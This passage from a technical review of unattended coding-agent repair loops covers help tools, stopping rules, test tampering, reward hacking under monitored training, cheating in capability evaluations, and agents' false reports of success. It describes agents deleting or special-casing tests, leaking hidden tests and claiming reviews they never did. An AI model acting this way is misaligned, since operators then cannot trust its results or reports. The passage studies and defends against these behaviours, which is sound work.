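The models behaved very differently. For runs with a persistent barrier, the table shows how the tool changed the share that used up the budget, in percentage points. It also shows the share of runs with the tool in which the agent asked for help, and the share of those requests that contained enough information to act on.

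| Model | Change in runs that used up the budget | Asked for help | Requests with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −40.0 | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −36.6 | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −64.6 | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −73.3 | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −0.2 | 49.4% | 72.4% |
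| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.6 | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The two GPT-5.6 models never used up their budgets, even without the tool, but the tool reduced their unnecessary calls. The Qwen models rarely used up their budgets either, because they usually ended the run and marked the patch as unverified. The tool's average effect therefore depends on which models an operator uses.

When a model rarely asks for help, the harness can detect signs that it is blocked and prompt it to ask. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the recorded outputs matched a known pattern, such as a refused edit, a folder owned by the administrator and a refused change of permissions, the harness reminded the model to consider what work was still possible and offered it a partly completed help request. Requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs with persistent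 barriers. A script removed the barrier after each accepted request, and the share of these tasks the model eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success rate on tasks without a fault barely changed.

### What an agent with nobody to call can do

A tool for asking a human for help is much less useful in a loop that runs overnight with nobody to answer. The agent can still do any work that the fault doesn't prevent. If it can edit the code but not run the tests, it can save a patch and mark it as unverified. If it can't edit the code, it can record its diagnosis and end the run. Ending early saves money and leaves less time for risky improvisation, even if nobody reads the diagnosis until morning.

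Software could handle some requests that would otherwise go to a person. A script removed the barriers in the Qwen experiment, and an operator could write similar scripts to fix known faults, for example by replacing a broken sandbox or freeing disk space. The operator should decide in advance which faults the scripts may fix. A permission may be withheld deliberately, and a script that grants whatever the agent requests would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

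An operator with several tasks can also let the harness set a blocked task aside and start the next. Lee's system did this with a list of features to skip after connection and login failures. Without such a list, a faulty server can use up the repair budget for every task that depends on it.

### Getting a stuck agent moving again

When the environment works but the agent is stuck, a short message may be enough to get it unstuck. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks the run's record for fixed patterns, such as the same command producing the same failure. When it finds one, it sends the model a message noting the repetition and instructing it to do something else. The check needs no extra model calls.

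Nanda and colleagues used a second model to look for a wider range of problems, including loops, failed tool calls and work that strayed from the instructions. This model read the agent's record at regular intervals while the agent worked. When it found a problem, the harness added advice to the agent's conversation, such as reusing a file's contents from earlier in the session instead of reading the file again.

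A language model then judged whether the agent had recovered, based on up to 15 later steps. An agent counted as recovered if it stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress, even if it went on to fail the task. For reasoning problems, the category that covers loops, 94% of agents recovered in sessions with a single message and 74% in sessions with several. The first figure is too high because an agent that stayed stuck would usually have triggered another message and been counted in the second group. Across both groups, about 80% recovered, though some of these agents would have done so without advice.

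The fairest test was a 15-day trial in which half the sessions had the system switched on. Those sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens on average and needed 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers. These averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the effect on stuck agents was probably larger.

If the whole run has failed, the harness can start another with information from the first. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave agents one more attempt at each of 257 tasks they had failed. The agents solved 6 with only the evaluator's feedback, 24 with a general summary of the failed run, and 56 (21.8%) with a structured diagnosis. The diagnosis led to instructions on what to examine, what to do, how to check the result, and when to stop or hold back. In one case, where a cloud service was sending traffic to the wrong port, the instructions were to compare the port settings, correct any mismatch,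 test the connection, and not submit until the test succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summaries and the diagnoses, while Qwen3.5-Plus did the repairs. Part of the diagnoses' gain over evaluator feedback may therefore come from another model's help, but the summaries had the same help and worked less well. Loops remained difficult. The system identified the main cause in only 6 of the 26 runs with loops, and the next attempt solved 5 of the 26 tasks.

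### The cost of stopping too early

A harness that stops an agent at the first sign of trouble will also end runs that could have succeeded. In ImpasseBench, the help tool led to ten clear mistakes of this kind, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. The sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls, but the agents asked for help and left empty patches. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the change was not statistically significant. Agents can also quit too early after receiving advice. This ended 22% of a sample of runs that didn't recover in the Meta study, while in 37% the agent ignored the advice.

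Even an accurate detector can interrupt many healthy runs if it checks every step. *JevCoder* (2026) tested a model that judges whether a new command merely rewrites an earlier one. The model recognised 99.4% of the repeats and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the other pairs. If that 0.6% rate applied independently to each step, a healthy 100-step run would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰). After a single alarm, it is therefore better to send the agent a message than to end the run.

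In the same study, a detector set to block no more than 1% of new commands that edited source files still blocked 61.9% of the scored steps in runs with at least ten identical commands in a row. Repeated commands are easier to detect than repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause, because an agent making those attempts may edit files constantly and never repeat a command.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a simple rule to flag possible loops, and a language model reviews a run only after it is flagged. The model sees a digest of the run, including its last 24 actions. It is told to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as changing failures or a narrower search, and to treat the run as a probable dead end if it has gone far past the typical length and the same failures keep recurring. Length alone is weak evidence, because in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study successful runs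 were often longer than failed runs on the same task.

### A stopping rule

The following rule combines these findings. No study has tested it as a whole, so the numbers are only starting points.

1. Set a limit of six repair rounds for the whole task, including any restart. For an agent without clear rounds, use a step limit that nearly all of its ordinary runs stay under.
2. After each round, run the tests on the current code. Count the round as progress only if the new program passes more tests than the best one so far.
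3. After one round without progress, point this out to the model and ask for a different explanation of the failure. After two in a row, restart from the original code with a short diagnosis of what went wrong.
4. Stop if the restarted attempt also has two rounds in a row without progress, if it reaches the limit, or if a problem in the environment persists after three tries. Save the best program and write a report.

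The limit of six comes from Lee's data, where every test family that converged without deleting a test did so within six retries. The evidence is thin, because one of those families also weakened a test. For short programs, one or two repairs before a restart are usually enough. With ImpasseBench's limit of 80 steps, 98.5% of runs finished when there was no fault or only a temporary one, but larger projects may need more steps.

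In the alternating example, the first repair counts as progress because it raises the number of passing tests from one to two. The second repair passes only one test and the third just equals the best result, so the harness then restarts. If it had compared each program only with the previous one, it would have counted the third repair as progress and continued.

The harness must measure progress with its own copy of the tests, or the agent could appear to make progress by deleting the ones that fail. With only a few tests, a useful repair may not change the number that pass, which is one reason to allow a second round before restarting. If an agent investigating a bug report has no failing test yet, the harness can check for new information instead, such as a script that reproduces the bug or a result that rules out a suspected cause.

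The loop should also stop as soon as it succeeds, and test results are a much better sign of success than the model's own assessment. Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to the 900 recorded runs in their revision experiment. When the loop stopped based on the model's assessment alone, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Requiring the program to pass the visible tests as well reduced this to 2.4%. These were short functions with good visible tests, so the second figure would probably be higher in a large project.

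The final report should let someone continue without reading the whole record. In ImpasseBench, a second Gemini 3.5 Flash run on sqlparse produced a good example. The agent named the folder it couldn't change, described its failed attempt to change the permissions, and asked for write access. It also said that work could resume once its user account could write to the folder and the files in it.

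Agents that ask for help describe what is blocking them more reliably than what they have already done. A language model rated 3,149 help requests from the benchmark and found that nearly all fully explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. The harness can supply these facts from its own records by attaching the saved patch, the latest test results and the hash of the code tested. A loop that normally installs its own repairs should leave the existing version in place if it stops without a verified repair.

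## Deleted, weakened and bypassed tests

An agent can end a repair loop by correcting the code or by deleting, weakening or bypassing the tests, and the loop records a pass either way. For example, the earlier function that sums everything in even positions returns 54 for `[30, 13, 24, 321]`, where the test expects 0. Without fixing the bug, an agent could delete the test, change the expected value to 54, or add a branch that returns 0 for that one list, but the function would still wrongly include even numbers when summing other lists.

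The table sorts test tampering into five kinds and gives a legitimate change that can look the same in a patch.

| Kind of tampering | Legitimate change that looks similar |
|---|---|
| Deleting or skipping a failing test | Removing the test of a feature that the task removes |
| Loosening an assertion | Allowing for rounding error in a decimal result |
| Changing an expected value | Updating stored output after a requested change of format |
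| Special-casing the test inputs in the program | Handling an exception that the task describes |
| Altering how the test software selects, compares or reports results | Repairing a broken test configuration |

Special-casing leaves the test files untouched, so a check for edited tests misses it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found less obvious ways to pass a test from inside the program. Some agents returned objects that counted as equal to any value, and others wrote functions that counted their own calls to give different answers to the same input.

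### Telling tampering from a legitimate edit

Agents often have good reasons to change tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for performance problems in real projects, found 472 fixes that touched test files. Of these, 56% added test cases, 25% modified existing ones, 19% did both, and only three removed any. In many of the modified files, the agent had regenerated stored outputs. This is normal when the output was supposed to change, but if the program has a new bug, regenerating the file records the faulty output as the expected result.

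A reviewer often can't tell from the patch alone whether an edit to a test is legitimate. Changing the expected value to 54 is correct if the user has asked for the function to add up every number in even positions, but it is tampering if the task still asks for odd numbers only. The reviewer therefore has to work out the expected value from the task, not from what the code returns.

Running the original tests on the final code also helps, because it shows which failures the agent's test edits have hidden. Each of these failures should be a result of what the task required. For a bug fix, the edited tests should also fail on the unrepaired code, as any new test for the bug should.

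The timing of an edit can also matter. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), Gemini CLI deleted the test script in several runs after its program had passed. The programs were correct, so the deletions didn't hide a failure, though they are still a nuisance for whoever owns the tests. The agent was probably clearing away files that it mistook for its own.

An agent may also be right that a test is wrong and still have no authority to change it. In one ImpossibleBench task, a test for the scikit-learn library contained a false assertion about copied objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and explained why in a comment. A maintainer might well accept that edit, but the agent's instructions were to leave the tests alone and report any that were wrong, so Zhong and colleagues count the edit as cheating. An unattended agent with permission to correct tests would also change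 them when it was mistaken, with nobody there to object.

### Why agents tamper

When tests supply the reward in training, a patch that passes by tampering can earn as much as a real repair, while an honest report of failure usually earns nothing. Suppose that a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and an honest attempt passes with probability p. Suppose also that tampering always produces a pass, but that the grader detects it with probability d and then replaces the reward with a penalty of c. Tampering earns more on average when

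1 − d(1 + c) > p

On an impossible task, p is 0. Without a penalty, tampering then has a higher expected score than honest work unless the grader catches every case. With a penalty of 1, the grader has to catch at least half of the cases to remove that advantage. A model can learn to tamper without calculating any of this, because training makes whatever scored well more likely.

There is some evidence that training has this effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

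Letting agents submit several times with feedback, as a repair loop does, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of repository tasks in ImpossibleBench. It also raised honest success on the ordinary versions of the tasks from 80% to 83%, so removing the feedback would mean losing some repairs.

Agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because, in a complicated project, even a shortcut requires the agent to understand much of the code.

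### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench measures tampering by giving models tests they can't pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues took 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then had a language model alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" version changes one expected value, so a test of the earlier function might expect 13 instead of 12 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]`. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

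For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the altered tests rejected both the official fix and an empty patch. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed them to prioritize the task description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had violated these instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

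The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, edits to the tests accounted for more than 79% of cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing and altered comparisons. Protecting only the test files would therefore stop a much larger share of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder than by GPT-5 and o3.

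These percentages don't estimate how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary work, where most tests agree with the task. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that wrong tests aren't rare, so an agent working on a real backlog will sometimes encounter tests it can't pass without cheating.

*Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this newer model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%. The tasks may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these figures can't show how much the models have improved since Opus 4.1, but they suggest that hacking had become less common without disappearing.

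### Tasks that agents can solve honestly

EvilGenie, by Gabor and colleagues, gives agents 154 hard but solvable LiveCodeBench problems and easy opportunities to cheat. Each agent works in a folder with the problem, its own program, a test script and most of the test cases, and it can edit all of them. The researchers hold back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

Nine of the problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table reports the hard-coding on those nine separately from the results on the other 145.

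| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Wrote a heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded test cases, nine faulty problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

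Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference between sound and faulty tests is very large. That difference also helps explain why GPT-5 looks so much worse on ImpossibleBench. Agents seem to hard-code answers mostly when they can't find a legitimate way to pass the tests.

The heuristics are harder to judge. Some programs solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed answer for large ones. This may be acceptable if the model clearly describes it as a best effort, but in an unattended loop it is an incorrect program that may still pass its tests.

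Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common harness. They found no significant trend in the rate of cheating over time across all models, but the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the problems may just have become easier for these models, which may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

*TensorBench* (2026) found similar results on a larger codebase. Two language models reviewed 1,393 runs for weakened tests, empty patches and new tests that didn't check the requested feature. They flagged 1.5% of runs or fewer for five of the seven agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3. The two higher rates were mostly due to added tests that would pass whatever the code did. Such tests make a patch look better checked than it is, though they don't hide existing failures.

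*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, worked through small web applications in three steps each, and Dhuri examined 504 steps. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, as expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent added a marker to skip a test. If the steps were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% of steps.

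A broader screen flagged 45 steps, in which agents had removed 101 lines of assertions from existing test files. But the agents' version of the tests never passed when the repository's original tests failed, so the removals didn't hide any failure the original tests could detect. Dhuri doesn't report whether each removal was justified.

The agents also had little reason to tamper with the tests, since they passed 98.2% of the hidden tests in runs without a special rules file. The study is good evidence that current agents don't routinely sabotage tests when the work is going well, but weak evidence about how they behave after they have repeatedly failed.

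### High scores on visible tests of large programs

*SpecBench* tests for overfitting in programs too large for anyone to review properly. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

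Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measure the difference

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests passed. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness chose which version to develop further. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

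The most extreme case involved a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness discarded the real compiler because the lookup table had the higher visible score.

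The agent wrote the lookup table, and the harness then selected it. Any repair loop that keeps the best program so far runs the same risk, because that rule can stop a real solution from replacing a special-cased one.

Deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores arose because features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Much of the gap looks like incomplete engineering, although Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking". Incomplete engineering would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps in this study, while stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench.

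More visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. Longer searches didn't remove the gap either.

### Shortcuts during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports what Qwen-Turbo did while working on software tasks used for its training. An automated review assigned the model's runs to seven categories, which can overlap. A table in the paper gives the share of runs in each category that passed their tests. Across all runs, 60.0% passed.

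| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Made decisions based on how the grader might work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altered the test software or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searched outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved an actual solution, such as the original patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
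| Changed tests, expected outputs or skip rules | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The Qwen team describes these behaviours as open to hacking, and the categories are broad. The changed tests category, for example, includes an agent that only added a new file to reproduce a bug. The 30% figure for fitting code to visible tests therefore isn't comparable with EvilGenie's figures for hard-coded answers.

Runs in which agents altered tests or test settings passed less often than average. The team takes this as a sign that earlier protections had made those shortcuts less rewarding, but agents may instead have turned to them when they were already failing. Runs in which agents retrieved the solution had a higher pass rate, and retrieval leaves no trace in the test files.

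The team then trained the model with a monitor that examined its commands, edits and network use and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. AI agents periodically looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed and triggered the monitor was 28.57% after ordinary training and 0.56% after monitored training. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

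An ordinary benchmark would have combined the two groups and reported a pass rate of 68.8% for the model trained without the monitor and 61.1% for the model trained with it. The model with far more suspicious passes would have looked better. The improvement from the monitor may be smaller than it seems, because the same monitor guided the training and measured the result. The model could have learned shortcuts that weren't on the monitor's list of patterns.

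### The effect on measurements of ability

Cheating can make measurements of a model's ability almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates new AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task prohibits. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

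| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

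The same problem affects benchmarks of self-repair, although few repair studies report how they treated suspicious passes.

### Read-only and hidden tests

Making the tests read-only is the simplest protection. On ImpossibleBench, this prevented agents from editing the tests while preserving their honest performance, and it worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1. It didn't stop agents from special-casing tests or altering how comparisons work. The protection also has to cover the settings that decide which tests run, the stored outputs and the test software, since an agent can change a result through any of these. Restoring clean copies of these files before each test run has much the same effect.

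Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, because the agents couldn't see which wrong answer the tests required. But the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they no longer had the feedback they needed to repair their code. Keeping one set of tests visible and another hidden avoids much of this loss.

The hidden tests have to stay hidden while the agent's code runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions show how code under test can leak information if the agent can read the output and submit again. The harness should run the hidden tests once, after the final submission, and return no details to the agent. If it sends the failures back for another round, the tests are no longer hidden, and the next decision needs new ones.

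In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test case because the cases were too weak to expose them. No hard-coded program passed all the hidden cases on problems with sound tests. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case, so a failed hidden test is a good reason to reject a program but weak evidence of cheating.

### Instructions and permission to stop

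On short problems, the wording of the instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Every version of the prompt prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest also required the model to pass them all, while the strictest required it to stop if a test was wrong and not to fit the code to that test.

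On repository tasks, the same kind of instruction helped much less. For the OpenAI models, it worked better to let the agent submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and immediately ended the run. The table gives cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | Not given | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
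| Strict prompt and a way to end the run | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |

The strict prompt already included an instruction to stop, but the harness kept prompting agents for another submission. Giving agents a way to stop removed that contradiction, and Zhong and colleagues report a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. ImpasseBench found a similar benefit from a help tool when the environment was at fault, though the effect again varied widely between models.

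Letting the agent report that a test is wrong matters more once the tests are read-only. The agent can't correct a wrong test that is protected, and if the loop accepts only a pass, it can succeed only by special-casing the test. An operator who locks the tests should therefore also accept such reports. If nobody is available overnight, the harness can leave the test in place and set the task aside like any other blocked task.

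Extra rules can also make an agent perform worse. Dhuri gave agents a 278-word file of general coding rules, including one about requests that a client might send twice. Codex applied that rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file had no rule about tampering, so the study doesn't test such a rule directly. But it did test enforcement at other boundaries, where a software gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent. Making test files read-only likewise doesn't depend on how the agent interprets a written rule.

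### Reviewing the changes

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect cheating in EvilGenie. Checks for edited files missed all the hard-coding, because it was inside the agents' programs, and mostly flagged Gemini's deletions. Hidden tests made both kinds of mistake described above. A GPT-5 judge that read the problem and the final program did best. On problems with sound tests, it missed none of the confirmed cases and raised one false alarm.

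That result is based on only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or heuristics. The researchers also assumed that most programs contained no cheating if no method had flagged them, so they wouldn't have counted cheating that every method missed.

Model reviewers do much worse on larger changes. When Zhong and colleagues gave models records of successful cheating, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of reward hacks on a 2026 benchmark cited by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues.

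A plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer. In one task, the agent had to replace outdated names for database settings, but an altered test required the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that favoured the old name and justified this as backward compatibility. The reviewing model, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation even though the code contradicted the task.

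Review is easier if the agent has to submit test changes separately from its repair. The harness can then run the original tests on the repair and hold the test changes until someone approves them. For each change, the agent should name the requirement that makes the old test wrong and give the result of running that test on the new code. The reviewer can then check the expected value against the task without searching for the edit in a large patch.

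Detecting special-casing still requires reading the program. Branches that mention test inputs, file names or expected strings are an obvious warning sign, but an agent can overfit without any of these. Running the program on new inputs is a stronger check, because a lookup table or a branch written for one list doesn't cover them. For the function at the start of this section, `[4, 1, 3]` would be enough to reveal the problem, since the correct answer is 3 and the function with its added branch would return 7.

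## False reports of success

An agent that does not alter the tests can still mislead its operator in its final message. Researchers call it overclaiming when an agent reports more work, checking or success than the record of its run supports. Overclaiming matters most when nobody watches the run, because an operator may read only the final message before accepting a repair, and another agent may treat that message as fact.

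### Four kinds of false report

False reports differ in how much checking lies behind them. Each of these examples comes from a published trajectory.

1. An honest mistake after real checks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a database task in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had to get the same indexes. The agent ran two tests that compared the indexes, both passed, and it reported "All tasks complete." But the code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a composite key (a key made of several columns).
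2. A claim broader than the checks support. In another of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next try.
3. A claim with no check behind it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases. The file it submitted differed from every version it had run.
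4. Fabricated evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It opened one file, wrote that it had read all 240 in full, and missed all three planted errors.

These labels describe the evidence behind a claim, not the model's intent. Claude Sonnet 5 cited a review that never took place, but the trajectory doesn't show whether it meant to deceive. A reader can find the errors about the plugin, the submitted file and the proofs by comparing the model's report with the commands. The index error is harder to find because the tests were relevant and passed, so someone has to read the code or try a table with a composite key.

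### False reports in real use

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model judged whether the agent had overstated its success and whether the case was severe. Severe cases were those where the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production.

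The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions, or about 1% of the two groups combined. The study's summary gives a rate of around 2% for the 8,600 sessions, but that figure matches only the SWE-chat sessions.

In one example, an agent had to update a project's integration tests and removed one that was failing. It mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

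In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including sessions from SWE-chat. They used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, so at most 18% of the sessions contained such an episode. In one, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete, and it replied that all ten of the feature's tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

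The study can't count false reports that nobody noticed or complained about. In its data, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total rate of episodes fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The increase in share isn't statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Some of the apparent growth may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common in the later months and had a higher share of inaccurate reports (26.66% of episodes) than editor sessions (20.36%).

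To find out what false reports get wrong, Yang, He and colleagues started with 1,221 reporting problems from that study. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims, and they could classify 339 of them. Some claims appear in more than one row of the table.

| Category | What was wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
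| Overstated success | Part of the required work was missing | 110 |
| | The code didn't work under a promised condition | 71 |
| | The agent treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked | 56 |
| Misreported observation | The result of a check | 21 |
| | What the agent had done, or when | 13 |
| | A number | 11 |
| Misattributed evidence | The work or result belonged to a different feature, service or dataset | 13 |
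| | It belonged to a different version | 12 |
| | The information came from a different source | 3 |
| Faulty explanation | The agent presented an unproven cause as established | 25 |
| | It stated a false technical rule | 17 |

Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success. The claims include only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so the percentage doesn't show how often reports overstate success. An unfinished feature is also easier to notice than a wrong number in a summary, which may inflate the percentage.

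To better estimate how common false reports are, the researchers randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. They then compared the claims in each report with the agent's commands and their output. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established. Most claims were still sound. The published accuracy figures for the team's automatic detector imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 claims used to test it, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

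### Controlled tests

In real sessions it is often unclear what the agent should have done. Smyth and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty with OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review a set of files and explain how they scoped the review. Its five scenarios include auditing security, checking a release and vetting proofs, and each has between 100 and 519 files to read. Most models ran in their makers' coding tools.

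The harness recorded which files each agent had opened, directly or through subagents (other agents to which it handed part of the work). The test was lenient, counting a file as covered if a single line found only in that file had appeared in the output of any command. If an agent had missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the harness's record and classified the report as admitting the gap, leaving it out, or falsely claiming a full review. The researchers call reports in the last two categories misleading.

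| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Of those, misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 90.2% |
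| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 82.5% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

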